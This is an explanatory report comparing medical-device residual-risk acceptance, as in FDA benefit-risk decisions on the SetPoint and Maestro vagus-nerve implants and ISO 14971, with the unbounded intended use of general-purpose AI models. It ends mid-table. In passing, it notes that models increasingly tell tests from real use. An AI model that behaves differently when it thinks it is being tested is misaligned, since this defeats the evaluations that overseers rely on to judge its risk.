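# Accepting residual risk when a product has no bounded intended use: medical devices and general-purpose AI models

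## Residual risk, intended use and the argument that connects them

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a product's maker has applied protective measures. Most useful products carry some, so somebody has to decide how much is tolerable. Medical device regulators decide by weighing the residual risk against the device's benefit in its stated use. General-purpose AI models have no single stated use. A person with rheumatoid arthritis might have a nerve implant that does one job, and might use an AI model in one afternoon to fix some code, ask about a drug's side effects and work through a chemistry problem. Regulators can say what they weighed the implant's risk against, but it is much less clear what the model's risk should be weighed against, or who should weigh it.

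The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the SetPoint System, a nerve-stimulating implant, for sale in July 2025. The implant is about 2.5 centimetres long, sits against the vagus nerve on the left side of the neck and stimulates the nerve for one minute a day. According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025), it is approved for adults with moderately to severely active rheumatoid arthritis who have responded poorly to, or could not tolerate, at least one biological or targeted drug. People who have a pacemaker or have lost their spleen should not receive it.

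In the main trial, surgeons implanted the device in 242 patients, and researchers activated it in 122 of them and left it inactive in the other 120. After twelve weeks, 35 per cent of the active group had responded, meaning roughly a 20 per cent improvement on a standard arthritis measure, compared with 24 per cent of the inactive group. The true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from under one percentage point to 23. Four patients (1.6 per cent) had a serious complication from surgery to implant or remove the device, and all four complications resolved. The FDA concluded that the probable benefit outweighed the probable risks.

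*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, defines general-purpose AI as any model or system that can handle many kinds of task, not just those of a single job or field. Narrow AI does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. The report classes some models that predict the structure of biological molecules as general-purpose, because other people can adapt them to many further tasks. It also distinguishes a model, the underlying program, from a system, which combines one or more models with whatever makes them usable, such as a chat window. FDA calls a general-purpose model a "foundation model".

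An AI system that writes working software can also help someone write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers added safeguards and released the models, thereby accepting the residual risk, whether or not they used that term.

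### The basic terms

The medical device field takes most of its vocabulary from *Medical devices* (2019), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that is better known as ISO 14971. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and its severity.

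Implant surgery close to the vagus nerve is a hazard, and one harm it can cause is a weakened vocal cord, which patients notice as hoarseness. Eleven of the 242 trial patients had a non-serious case linked to the surgery. The symptoms usually clear within weeks or months, though in rare cases they are permanent. The risk is the combination of how often this harm occurs and how severe it is. Bengio and colleagues define risk in almost the same words, so at least this term has the same meaning in both fields.

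ISO defines residual risk as the risk that remains after the maker has put its risk controls in place. For the implant, those controls include surgeon training and a warning to keep electrical cutting tools at least two centimetres away from the device. The maker has to assess the remaining hazards both individually and together. The combined risk is called the overall residual risk, and the maker may hold it to a different standard from the individual risks.

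The acceptability criterion is the rule, ideally set in advance, for how much remaining risk a decision-maker may accept. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria but does not specify an acceptable level of risk. Other industries sometimes use a number. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and finds that AI developers mostly base their criteria on what a model can do, treating that ability as a stand-in for risk.

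Devices usually need a more flexible test than a numerical limit on risk, because a complication that would be intolerable in a treatment for mild discomfort may be worth risking in a treatment for a crippling disease. That test is the benefit-risk determination, a judgement of whether a product's benefits for its stated use outweigh its remaining risks. ISO defines benefit quite narrowly, as a good effect on someone's health, on the management of patients or on public health, whereas harm can also include damage to a building.

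Intended use is the use a maker has in mind for a product, as shown by the specifications, instructions and information it supplies. ISO lists the typical elements as the medical condition, the patients, the part of the body, the kind of user, the setting and the way the device works. Each can be specified for the SetPoint implant, most in a single line, but even the medical condition would be hard to specify for a general-purpose model. The legal tests of intended use also cover more than the label, including advertising, for instance. ISO has a separate term, reasonably foreseeable misuse, for use, deliberate or accidental, that the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour.

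Several parties judge the risk of a medical device. The manufacturer first decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. For a high-risk device such as an implant, FDA then makes its own determination. A doctor and a patient still have to decide whether the device suits that patient, and ISO leaves this decision outside its standard because it can depend on the patient's health and wishes. With a general-purpose model, the developer mostly makes the judgement alone, under a policy it wrote itself. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such policies in 2025, and describe AI risk management as still largely voluntary.

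### The device reasoning as an argument

The numbered argument below is this report's reconstruction of regulators' reasoning, drawn from US law, FDA's regulations and practice, and ISO 14971. Regulators do not normally write their reasoning out in this form.

1. The uses are specified, so makers and regulators can list the hazards and the people exposed to them.
2. The benefit is specified too, and researchers have measured it for those same uses.
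3. The people at risk are mostly the people who benefit, and they can choose.
4. The estimates of benefit and risk are good enough to compare, and people can find and correct errors in them.
5. An accountable body can refuse the product or withdraw it.

Therefore, a regulator may accept the remaining risk when the benefit outweighs it.

The argument concludes that a device may be marketed if its benefits outweigh its risks. The five premises explain why that condition should be enough, but they don't show that any particular device meets it. If one of the premises fails, someone could still compare benefits and risks, but it would be harder to justify using the comparison to decide whether the device may be marketed.

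Under the U.S. Code (2010), safety and effectiveness are relative to the people a device is meant for and the conditions of use on its label, so no device is safe in general. The same implant that FDA found acceptable for one arthritis patient is contraindicated for another who has a pacemaker, which FDA's template for approval summaries defines as a situation where the risk clearly outweighs any probable benefit. General-purpose AI models often work in what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every way people might use a system. It can also be unclear who will bear the effects, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, especially once other companies have built the model into their own products.

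The measured benefit has to come from the same uses as the risk. In its regulation on determining safety, FDA (2012) treats a device as safe when valid scientific evidence shows that the probable health benefits, for the intended uses and with adequate directions and warnings, outweigh any probable risks. In the SetPoint trial, among patients who had tried only one earlier drug of the relevant kind, 44 per cent responded to stimulation and 19 per cent to the inactive device. Among those who had tried four or more, 30 per cent responded to stimulation and 35 per cent to the inactive device. These subgroups are small, FDA described only a trend, and it approved the implant for both sets of patients. Still, the apparent benefit varied widely even for one device and one disease. A general-purpose model brings different benefits to different people, and no single trial result could measure the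 benefit of both a repaired program and a correct answer about a drug. Test scores are an uncertain substitute, because they often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice.

The premise about who bears the risk has the weakest support in the texts. FDA's regulation does not require that the people at risk be the ones who benefit, and ISO plainly expects some harm to reach "other persons" besides patients and users. But with an implant, the two groups are almost the same, and that seems to be a large part of why the risk is morally acceptable. A patient who accepts a small chance of a serious complication in return for a chance of less pain is trading one part of her own welfare against another. ISO also observes that people judge a risk partly by whether exposure to it seems involuntary. Even the patient's choice is not perfectly free, since the implant may turn out to be impossible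 to remove safely. With a general-purpose model, the victim of AI-assisted malware may never have used the model or heard of it, was never asked to accept the risk, and may have received none of the benefit.

The quality of the estimates also matters. FDA does not accept isolated case reports or unsupported opinion as proof that a device is safe, though it may consider them when identifying a device whose safety is in question. Even good evidence leaves gaps. During the SetPoint trial, some chargers failed to connect to the implant, and some surgeons used electrical cutting tools so near the device that they had to replace it. The company redesigned the charger and changed the label, but no trial tested the final design. FDA still approved the device and required the company to follow up.

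In the approval order, FDA (2025) requires a patient registry, with reports every six months for up to three years. The company must also report each year how many devices it has sold, because calculating an injury rate requires the number of implants. Correction after release is harder for general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues find that tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. A developer that has published a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, also cannot recall them.

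Discovering that a risk estimate was wrong is useful only if someone can act on it. FDA could have refused to approve the implant, and it restricted sales to prescription use and to practitioners the company has trained. It can withdraw approval if the company fails to meet any of the conditions, including the follow-up study. Any interested person can also petition for a review within 30 days after FDA publishes its decision. For general-purpose models, Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. A few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of the companies' voluntary practice legally required.

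## How device regulators weigh benefit against remaining risk

Manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971 to judge residual risk while they design a device. Under *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), FDA reviewers then examine the manufacturer's decisions about risk, including what risk it considered acceptable, and weigh benefit and risk themselves.

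### The manufacturer's steps under ISO 14971

The process starts with a policy in which senior managers decide how the company will set its criteria for acceptable risk, taking account of regulations, other standards, the state of the art and stakeholders' known concerns. *Policy for establishing criteria for risk acceptability according to ISO 14971:2019*, a guide from the training firm Medical Device HQ, reports that many companies skipped this step under the standard's previous edition, from 2007, and drew a risk matrix instead. A risk matrix is a grid of probability against severity in which the company marks each square as acceptable or not, but the grid doesn't explain why.

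The company then writes a plan for the particular device. The plan contains the criteria themselves, including criteria for risks whose probability nobody can estimate, and a method for judging the overall residual risk. Writing the plan early makes it harder for the company to change its standards once it knows how the device performs.

ISO leaves the acceptable level of risk to the manufacturer because that level depends on the device and its intended use, so two companies could both follow ISO 14971 and accept quite different risks. The standard defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" (quoted in Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971*), so even whether a device counts as safe depends on who decided what was unacceptable. A certificate of conformity is good evidence that a company followed a careful process and kept to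 its own criteria, but somebody outside the company has to judge whether those criteria were strict enough.

Once the plan is in place, the manufacturer describes the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, and looks for hazards in both. It also has to work out how each hazard could lead to harm. For the electrical cutting tools in the SetPoint trial, the hazard is the electrical energy, and the hazardous situation is an operation in which the tool comes too near. The harm is whatever the patient suffers as a result, such as a longer operation.

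Next the manufacturer estimates each risk. According to MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, the probability of harm combines the chance that the hazardous situation arises with the chance that it then leads to harm. Suppose, for illustration, that surgeons brought the tool too close in one operation in 50, and one such mistake in ten injured the patient. The probability of harm would be 1/50 × 1/10, or one in 500 operations. The manufacturer then compares the probability and severity with its criteria. Where it cannot estimate a probability, it lists the possible consequences and uses those instead.

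ISO ranks the ways to reduce a risk. The manufacturer should first try to make the design or the manufacturing process inherently safe, for instance by building an implant that a cutting tool cannot damage. The second option is to add protective measures, such as a shield or an alarm. The last is to provide information for safety, meaning warnings and sometimes training, because it only works if people read, remember and act on it. The manufacturer must also check that each measure works and has not created a new risk.

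The manufacturer then evaluates every residual risk against the criteria in the plan. If a risk fails them and further control is not practicable, the manufacturer can gather data and literature to find out whether the benefits of the intended use outweigh the risk. Mitigon's *ISO 14971:2019*, a software vendor's guide, calls the fuller treatment of this step the most significant addition in the 2019 edition. If the evidence does not show that the benefits outweigh the risk, the manufacturer can change the design or narrow the intended use. If it does neither, the risk remains unacceptable.

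A manufacturer needs to weigh an individual risk against benefit only if the risk fails the acceptability criteria. At the end, the manufacturer weighs the overall residual risk against the benefits of the whole device. Twenty small risks may each be acceptable and still add up to more risk than a patient would accept. If the overall risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must tell users about the significant risks that remain.

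### How far the manufacturer has to go

The word "practicable" raises the question of cost, which has long been disputed in Europe. Hovestadt's *Risk Management in Medical Devices and Artificial Intelligence* traces the European rule to the older device directives, which required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" while taking account of the state of the art and a high level of protection. Read literally, this duty has no end, because an engineer can nearly always add another sensor or round of testing if somebody will pay for it.

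The 2007 edition of ISO 14971 discussed reducing risk until it was as low as reasonably practicable, an approach that allows manufacturers to consider cost. In 2012 the European standards bodies published their own edition, which kept the main text but added annexes listing where it fell short of EU law. According to the annexes, the EU directives did not allow manufacturers to weigh cost when reducing risk, and also required them to reduce risks that the international text let them dismiss as negligible.

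Manufacturers objected that nobody could show they had met a duty without a limit, and that a device too expensive for hospitals to buy protects no one. But there was some justification for the annexes, because a company allowed to cite cost as a reason not to reduce a risk is in effect putting a price on a patient's injury, and it has an obvious interest in keeping that price low.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, kept the requirement that manufacturers reduce risk as far as possible, and defined this to mean as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, if thicker insulation would make an electrical fault slightly rarer but would also require a larger implant and a riskier operation, the manufacturer can leave the insulation as it is.

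The definition does not mention cost. An expensive safeguard does not worsen the ratio for any patient who gets the device, even if the higher price means fewer patients get it. A strict reader could still conclude that cost does not justify leaving out a safeguard, so the regulation probably settled less of the argument than it first appears to. ISO's 2019 edition mentions both approaches as policies a company might adopt. The European standards body accepted ISO's text unchanged, but a company selling in the EU still has to follow the EU's rule.

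European manufacturers must also show that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient. This duty is separate from the duty to reduce risk. Manufacturers must design out the hazards they can, even when a device has a large benefit, and a device may still be too dangerous to sell after they have done everything possible to reduce its risks.

### The American test

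US law requires FDA to weigh the "probable benefit to health" from using a device against the "probable risk of injury or illness". FDA generally takes "probable" to exclude theoretical benefits and risks. Valid scientific evidence must support the existence of each benefit and risk, but it can come from laboratory and engineering tests as well as from patients. This standard seems sensible for implants, since doctors have long experience with similar products. It would be harder to defend for general-purpose AI models, because some of the most serious harms people worry about have not happened yet.

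Effectiveness is a separate requirement from safety. FDA's regulations require clinically significant results in a significant portion of the target population, so a harmless device that does almost nothing should fail.

The 2019 guidance covers premarket approval, the route to market for high-risk devices such as the SetPoint implant, and De Novo classification, the route for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. De Novo devices may not need to offer as large a benefit. The guidance does not apply to the 510(k) route, in which FDA clears a device because it is similar enough to an older one. It is not legally binding, but it describes how reviewers generally reach their decisions.

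The table lists the factors that FDA considers. Reviewers apply all of them within the device's intended use and target population.

| Group | Factor | What reviewers consider |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Type | Longer life, fewer symptoms, better function or easier management of the disease |
| Benefit | Size | How much patients improve, and how much this varies between them |
| Benefit | Probability | What share of patients benefit, and whether doctors can identify them in advance |
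| Benefit | Duration | How long the effect lasts and whether patients need repeated treatment |
| Risk | Severity, type, number and rate | Serious and minor harms from the device, and complications of the procedure |
| Risk | Probability | What share of the intended patients would suffer harm, and whether it would recur |
| Risk | Duration | Whether the harm is temporary, reversible or permanent |
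| Risk | False results | For diagnostic tests, needless treatment or a missed disease |
| Additional | Uncertainty | The quality of the studies and how well they apply to ordinary patients and doctors |
| Additional | Patient-reported outcomes | Patients' own accounts of pain, function and quality of life |
| Additional | The disease | Its severity, its effects and how it progresses |
| Additional | Patient perspectives | How much risk patients would tolerate for the benefit |
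| Additional | Alternatives | How well other treatments or tests work, and how risky they are |
| Additional | Risk mitigation | Whether warnings, training or a narrower use would reduce harm |
| Additional | Postmarket data | Whether studies after approval could resolve the remaining doubts |
| Additional | Novelty and unmet need | Whether the device offers something that existing treatments do not |

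FDA attaches no numerical weights to these factors. Reviewers fill in a worksheet and give their reasons, which makes their judgement easier to inspect.

A hypothetical example in the guidance shows why a calculation would not be enough. A company offers a blood test for women whose mammograms look suspicious, to help doctors decide who needs a biopsy straight away. In a study of 400 women, the test gives 228 a negative result, meaning they could wait a few months. Of these, 225 have no cancer and three do. The test therefore spares 75 women an immediate biopsy for every cancer it misses. This ratio does not account for how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to have an unnecessary biopsy. FDA concludes that it might find the test not approvable and would probably consult an advisory panel first.

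FDA also gives simplified accounts of real decisions. One device monitored patients with heart failure and cut their time in hospital by about three days, but implanting it took two days in hospital, so the net gain was about one day. Similar products offered much the same benefit without an operation, and FDA refused the device. In another case, FDA approved a treatment for a rare and rapidly fatal cancer because it had less severe side effects than the standard treatment, although it seemed to work no better.

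FDA also found a permanent birth control implant not approvable. The implant had prevented pregnancy over two years with few adverse events, but some doctors had trouble placing it, and X-rays showed that it had fractured in a few women. Laboratory and animal tests had not predicted the fractures. FDA decided against the implant because nobody knew its long-term effects and women had safe, effective alternatives.

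The available alternatives mattered in all three cases. A benefit that justifies a risk when patients have no other treatment may not justify it after a better one arrives, so FDA warns that how it weighs benefit against risk for a type of device can change over time. Alternatives also affect how much uncertainty FDA accepts. It may approve a device with a very small and uncertain benefit if patients have no alternative and the probable benefits still outweigh the probable risks.

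FDA may accept more uncertainty than usual for new technology that meets an unmet need, partly because later versions may be better. Some of the benefit that FDA counts in the device's favour will therefore go to other people years later rather than to the first patients, who carry some of the risk.

FDA also takes account of patients' tolerance for risk, and calls a risk unreasonable only if no set of reasonable patients would accept it in return for the probable benefit. A treatment that most patients would turn down can therefore still qualify if some would reasonably choose it. In another of FDA's hypothetical examples, a memory implant carries an 8 per cent risk of serious harm from surgery alone, and FDA would probably approve it with prominent warnings and a restriction to highly trained doctors. One practical problem with this standard is finding out what patients would accept.

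### The Maestro weight-loss implant

In January 2015 FDA approved the Maestro Rechargeable System, an implant for treating obesity. Like the SetPoint device, it acts on the vagus nerve, but it blocks the nerve's signals instead of stimulating it, and does so in the abdomen. This is meant to make patients feel full sooner. Surgeons place a pulse generator under the skin of the chest wall and run two leads to the nerve near the stomach. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM* reproduces FDA's summary of the evidence, including detailed results.

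An earlier version had shown no benefit. In the EMPOWER trial of 294 people, patients with an active device lost 12.1 per cent of their excess weight in a year, and patients with an inactive one lost 12.0 per cent. The company, EnteroMedics, suggested that patients had not worn the external power equipment long enough each day. It built a rechargeable version and ran a second trial, ReCharge.

ReCharge randomly assigned 239 people, 162 to the real treatment and 77 to a sham. Sham patients had a similar number of incisions and received a dummy device with no leads. Its battery ran down like a real one, so they had to recharge it too. Both groups received counselling on diet and exercise. Patients did not know which group they were in until the whole trial had passed twelve months.

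The trial measured excess weight loss, which is the weight a patient lost as a share of the weight that had put them above a body mass index (BMI) of 25. It had two targets for effectiveness. The first was for the treated group to lose at least 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than the sham group, a difference the trial's designers considered clinically meaningful. The second was for at least 55 per cent of treated patients to lose a fifth of their excess weight and at least 45 per cent to lose a quarter.

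ReCharge missed both targets. The treated group lost an average of 24.4 per cent of their excess weight and the sham group lost 15.9 per cent, a difference of 8.5 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 3.1 to 13.9 points, so the device very probably had some effect. But the target required the whole interval to lie above 10. On the second target, 52.5 per cent of treated patients lost at least a fifth of their excess weight and 38.3 per cent lost at least a quarter.

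The safety results were better. Six of the 162 patients (3.7 per cent) had a serious adverse event related to the device, its implantation or the therapy, far below the trial's limit of 15 per cent. The figure was 8.6 per cent when complications of general surgery were included. Nobody died, but less serious problems were common. Heartburn or indigestion affected 24 per cent of those who received the active device, compared with 4 per cent of the sham group. This difference may have helped some patients guess which treatment they had.

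An advisory panel of outside experts voted on three questions in June 2014. The Hospitalist's *FDA panel votes favorably on implanted nerve-blocking device for obesity* reports that the panel voted 8 to 1 that there was reasonable assurance of safety and 5 to 4 that there was not reasonable assurance of effectiveness. It then voted 6 to 2, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks. So some members doubted that the device worked well enough but still thought its benefits outweighed its risks. Karen Woods, a gastroenterologist who voted yes on the last question, said less invasive treatments were needed and added, "I don't think we're going to do a lot of harm". Gary Falk, who voted no, said the result came close to clinical and statistical significance but did not reach it.

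The panel also had figures from eighteen months, when the gap between the groups had grown to 13.5 points. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because by then patients had begun to learn which device they had, and the researchers had data on only 72 per cent of the treated group and 55 per cent of the sham group. If patients who were doing badly were more likely to leave the treated group, the average would have overstated the device's benefit.

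### How the patient survey supported approval

FDA had sponsored its own survey to find out what patients would accept. *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) describes the survey, which covered 540 American adults with a BMI of at least 30. In a discrete-choice experiment, respondents chose repeatedly between imaginary weight-loss devices. One device might offer more weight loss with a higher risk of death, and another less weight loss with a milder operation. The devices also differed in how long the weight loss lasted, in side effects and in dietary restrictions.

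Researchers use the pattern across many choices to estimate how much each feature matters to people, since a single answer reveals little. They can then work out how people would trade one feature against another. If a certain weight loss adds as much to a device's appeal as a certain risk of death takes away, a patient should be indifferent between having both and having neither. Ho and colleagues turned these estimates into a tool that gives the smallest weight loss a patient would accept for a given risk, or the largest risk of death they would tolerate for a given weight loss. They also separated respondents by risk tolerance, since an average would have hidden the people most likely to want an implant.

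This mattered for the Maestro because the 10-point target reflected what the trial's designers thought worthwhile, and patients might reasonably be satisfied with less. In its announcement, carried in Nutrition Insight's *FDA approves first of kind device to treat obesity*, FDA acknowledged that the trial had missed its original endpoint, then cited the panel's advice and the survey, which had found a group of patients who would accept the implant's risks for the weight loss involved. FDA approved the device for adults with a BMI of 40 to 45, or of at least 35 with a related health condition, who had failed at least one supervised weight-loss programme.

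*Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, published by RTI International, the research institute that ran the survey with FDA, says this was the first approval in which FDA considered such evidence. It acknowledges that nobody can say how much the survey influenced the decision.

The published example is also hard to match to the trial. Ho and colleagues calculated that a risk-tolerant patient would need to lose about 10 per cent of total body weight for five years to accept a 0.01 per cent risk of death. An FDA reviewer told the panel that a typical patient weighing 225 pounds (102 kilograms), of which 84 pounds was excess, would lose about 20 pounds, or 9 per cent of body weight. But the sham group also lost weight, and the 8.5-point difference between the groups comes to about 7 pounds for this patient, or 3 per cent of body weight. The blinded comparison also lasted one year,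 not five.

The risk side of the comparison is also uncertain. The example's 0.01 per cent risk means one death in 10,000 patients, but only 157 people in the trial received the active implant. Even if the true death rate were one in 100, a group that size would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing no deaths. Experience with similar operations narrows the range of plausible death rates, but the trial alone could not show that the risk was as low as 0.01 per cent.

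The case shows how much room for judgement remains after everyone has seen the numbers. A manufacturer following ISO 14971 has to fix its criteria in advance, but FDA treated the failure to meet a preset target as one piece of evidence among several. This does not prove that FDA was wrong, because the tool covers many combinations of risk and benefit besides the published one, and some patients with severe obesity had few other options.

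*FDA finalizes guidance on weight-loss devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency's 2026 guidance lists improvements in heart and metabolic risk factors and in quality of life as benefits, alongside weight loss itself. In the ReCharge trial, changes in measures such as blood pressure and cholesterol did not differ significantly between the groups.

### Can a survey show what patients would accept?

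The obvious objection to the survey is that its choices were hypothetical. Someone who picks an imaginary implant on a computer screen will not have an operation, pay for it or live with the heartburn. Economists call such choices stated preferences, as opposed to revealed preferences, which people show by what they actually do. Any difference between the two is known as hypothetical bias. Some physicians and patient advocates urged caution about the obesity survey before it began, according to Medtech Insight's *Obesity Devices* (2012).

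The wording of the questions can also change the answers. In its 2016 guidance on patient preferences, FDA describes an experiment in which people imagined they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. More of them chose surgery when they heard that 90 per cent of patients survived it than when they heard that 10 per cent died.

FDA accepts that real choices avoid hypothetical bias, but says regulators usually cannot observe them in time. Patients cannot choose a device that is still under review, and there may be nothing on the market similar enough to compare it with. Real choices can also mislead, since a patient may turn down a treatment because of its price rather than its risk. FDA therefore recommends ways to make surveys more reliable, such as presenting each risk both as a chance of harm and as a chance of avoiding it, quizzing respondents on their understanding,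 and testing whether their answers are consistent. According to FDA, the obesity survey followed many of these recommendations.

These precautions help with confusion and careless answers but do less about hypothetical bias, because a person can understand every question, answer consistently and still feel differently on the morning of the operation. *Practical guidance for engaging patients in health research*, which came out of an expert meeting organised partly by the World Health Organization, described the usefulness of stated-preference studies as still not well established.

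A better defence of the surveys is that somebody has to decide how much weight loss is worth how much risk. Without evidence from patients, reviewers and panel members would have to rely on their own feelings about risk, and most of them do not have the disease. A survey at least makes the trade-off explicit. *The value of quantitative patient preferences in regulatory benefit-risk assessment* adds that measured preferences can be used to compare patients' tolerance of risk with regulators'.

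Patients can also refuse an approved implant. If the survey overstated people's willingness, many patients would say no when a surgeon explained the operation. This makes an error in the survey less dangerous, provided that patients get accurate information and that the people who say yes are the ones who bear the risk.

FDA has continued to use patient preference evidence, though not often. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* reports that this evidence had played a part in five completed decisions about marketing devices by 2020. *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies* found through interviews that European regulators seldom receive preference studies and do not consider them systematically.

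In March 2026 FDA replaced its 2016 guidance on patient preference information with a version that covers more kinds of decision. Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*, a law firm's analysis, describes one of the new examples. A manufacturer wanted to let patients use its kidney dialysis machine at home with no caregiver present, which is riskier. Its survey of 142 patients showed that they would accept the extra risk in return for easier access to treatment, and FDA allowed the new use. The law firm still considers FDA's record of relying on such studies limited.

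## What intended use settles, and products whose use is stated only in general terms

Excimer lasers remove tissue with pulses of ultraviolet light. FDA had allowed them onto the market for cutting and sealing soft tissue, but when a company wanted to offer one for correcting short sight, FDA decided this was a new intended use. It explained why in its guidance for manufacturers, *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998).

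The surgeon still removes tissue with a laser, but almost everything FDA has to weigh is different. The benefit is sharper vision, which the usual tests of laser surgery do not measure. The people at risk are the millions who are short-sighted, including children, and the hazards now include damage to their sight. The alternative to the laser is a pair of glasses instead of a scalpel.

A stated use determines which benefit counts, who faces the risk, which hazards the manufacturer has to look for and which alternatives the device is compared with. Without one, a company could weigh a laser's benefit in one operation against its risk in another, and it would be hard to show that the comparison was wrong. The argument for accepting a device's residual risk therefore assumes that somebody has specified the device's uses.

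### How the law decides what a product is for

Under the US regulation 21 CFR 801.4, *Meaning of intended uses*, intended use means the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. Evidence of that intent can come from the company's statements, the product's design or the circumstances in which the company sells it, so a manufacturer cannot settle a product's intended use just by writing a narrow label.

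FDA last changed the rule in 2021 and explained why in the Federal Register's *Regulations Regarding “Intended Uses”* (2021). Many of its examples involve sellers who used labels to try to disguise a product's intended use. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense and bath salts marked "not for human consumption", although the sellers knew that customers bought it to get high. The judge told the jury to ask what a reasonable person would conclude from all the evidence, and the jury convicted the defendants. FDA also says a product's design can be evidence, and gives the example of a stent, a tube that holds open a passage in the body, whose size suits a different use from the one the company states. *Five Ways FDA’s New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), by the law firm Sidley, lists a product's "well-known uses and abuses" among the possible kinds of evidence.

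Such a broad test could also catch honest companies, since the maker of an implant often learns that doctors are using it for a purpose the company never tested. An older version of the rule could be read as making the company responsible for any use it knew about. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (2021) recounts that FDA proposed deleting this provision in 2015, kept and arguably strengthened it in 2017, and then started over because of strong protest.

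Under the 2021 version, FDA does not treat a firm as intending an unapproved use of an authorised device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers use it that way, though that knowledge can still count alongside other evidence. FDA also says it would not hold safety warnings to doctors about an unapproved use against the company that sent them. Doing so would give companies a reason to keep quiet about dangers they had noticed.

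This protection applies only to products that FDA has already authorised for some use, and only to unapproved uses that health care providers have chosen. Most people who use a general-purpose AI model are not comparable professionals, so an AI developer could not claim the same protection without a further argument.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a device's "intended purpose" as the use the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions, in promotional or sales material and in its clinical evaluation (its review of the clinical evidence). This definition follows the manufacturer's account more closely than the American one, which leaves more room to consider design and circumstances.

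FDA reviewers also rely mostly on the manufacturer's account when they clear a device through the 510(k) route. In *Determination of Intended Use for 510(k) Devices* (2002), FDA instructs them to take the intended use from the proposed labelling, because the law generally limits them to it. If a reviewer sees that people will probably use the device for something else and that this could cause harm, the company has a chance to change the design. If it does not, a senior official can still clear the device on condition that the label warns about the other use, and FDA then relies on doctors to read the warning.

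### Misuse, off-label use and abuse

Dextromethorphan, an ingredient in some cough medicines, is a useful example because FDA determines intended use in much the same way for drugs as for devices. The manufacturer sells the medicine to suppress coughs, which is its intended use. A parent who measures the dose with a kitchen spoon and gives too much is misusing it in a foreseeable way. A doctor who prescribes it for nerve pain is using it off-label. This is generally legal in the US because FDA regulates what companies sell and claim, and mostly leaves the practice of medicine to doctors. A teenager who drinks the whole bottle to get high is deliberately abusing it.

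Foreseeable misuse can be deliberate, so a cough medicine manufacturer that knows teenagers overdose on its product to get high must include overdose in its list of hazards.

Whether a use counts as intended use or abuse can also depend on the seller. One man imported dextromethorphan, a cough medicine, and sold it for recreational use, which made the usual form of abuse the intended use of his product. Five of his customers died in the four months his company operated, and he went to prison for selling a misbranded drug.

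An AI developer that bans using its model to write malware, and does not seek customers who want to do so, probably does not intend that use under a test like FDA's. But the misuse is foreseeable, so a manufacturer following ISO would have to analyse it. Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier AI remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Some developers publish documents describing a model's intended uses and limitations, but the practice is uneven.

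The concept of off-label use is harder to apply to general-purpose AI models. A doctor can use a device off-label only if the label sets limits, and a developer that offers a model for "writing, coding and analysis" has excluded very little.

### Devices that FDA clears for general uses

Device law has dealt with open-ended products for decades, in part by leaving them mostly unregulated. eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments*, at 21 CFR 807.65(c), exempts makers of general-purpose articles, such as chemical reagents or laboratory equipment, from registering with FDA as device makers. The exemption applies only if people trained in using the articles generally know what they are for and the company does not label or promote them for medical uses.

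A centrifuge maker can therefore sell to a hospital without showing that the centrifuge benefits patients. If the maker promotes it for preparing blood samples for a particular medical test, the centrifuge becomes a medical device under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General purpose laboratory equipment labeled or promoted for a specific medical use*. Even then, it is in the lowest risk class and normally needs no review before sale.

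A general-purpose model that nobody promotes for medicine is a little like a reagent, but it differs from one on the first condition, because its users include people with no relevant training and even its developer does not know everything it can do. The exemption also concerns registration with a medical regulator, so it does not mean FDA decided that every use of a reagent is safe.

Other products are clearly medical but have a very broad use. FDA's 1998 guidance covers companies that want to add a specific use to a device already cleared for a general one. For treatment devices, FDA ranks uses from general to specific. A company might claim only that its device cuts or, with increasing specificity, that it cuts soft tissue, cuts the liver, or removes tumours that have spread to the liver. The most specific claims describe an effect on the patient's health, such as a longer remission.

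FDA then asks whether the specific use falls within the general one or is a new use, which may need full premarket approval. Among other things, it considers whether the use brings new risks, affects many more people or requires a different measure of success. It also considers whether the device is a tool that a surgeon uses to do something else, such as a scalpel, or the treatment itself, such as a machine that breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. The table gives some of FDA's examples.

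| General use | Specific use | FDA's decision | A main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound for examining soft tissue | Telling apart small structures such as tendons and nerves | Within the general use | No significant added risk |
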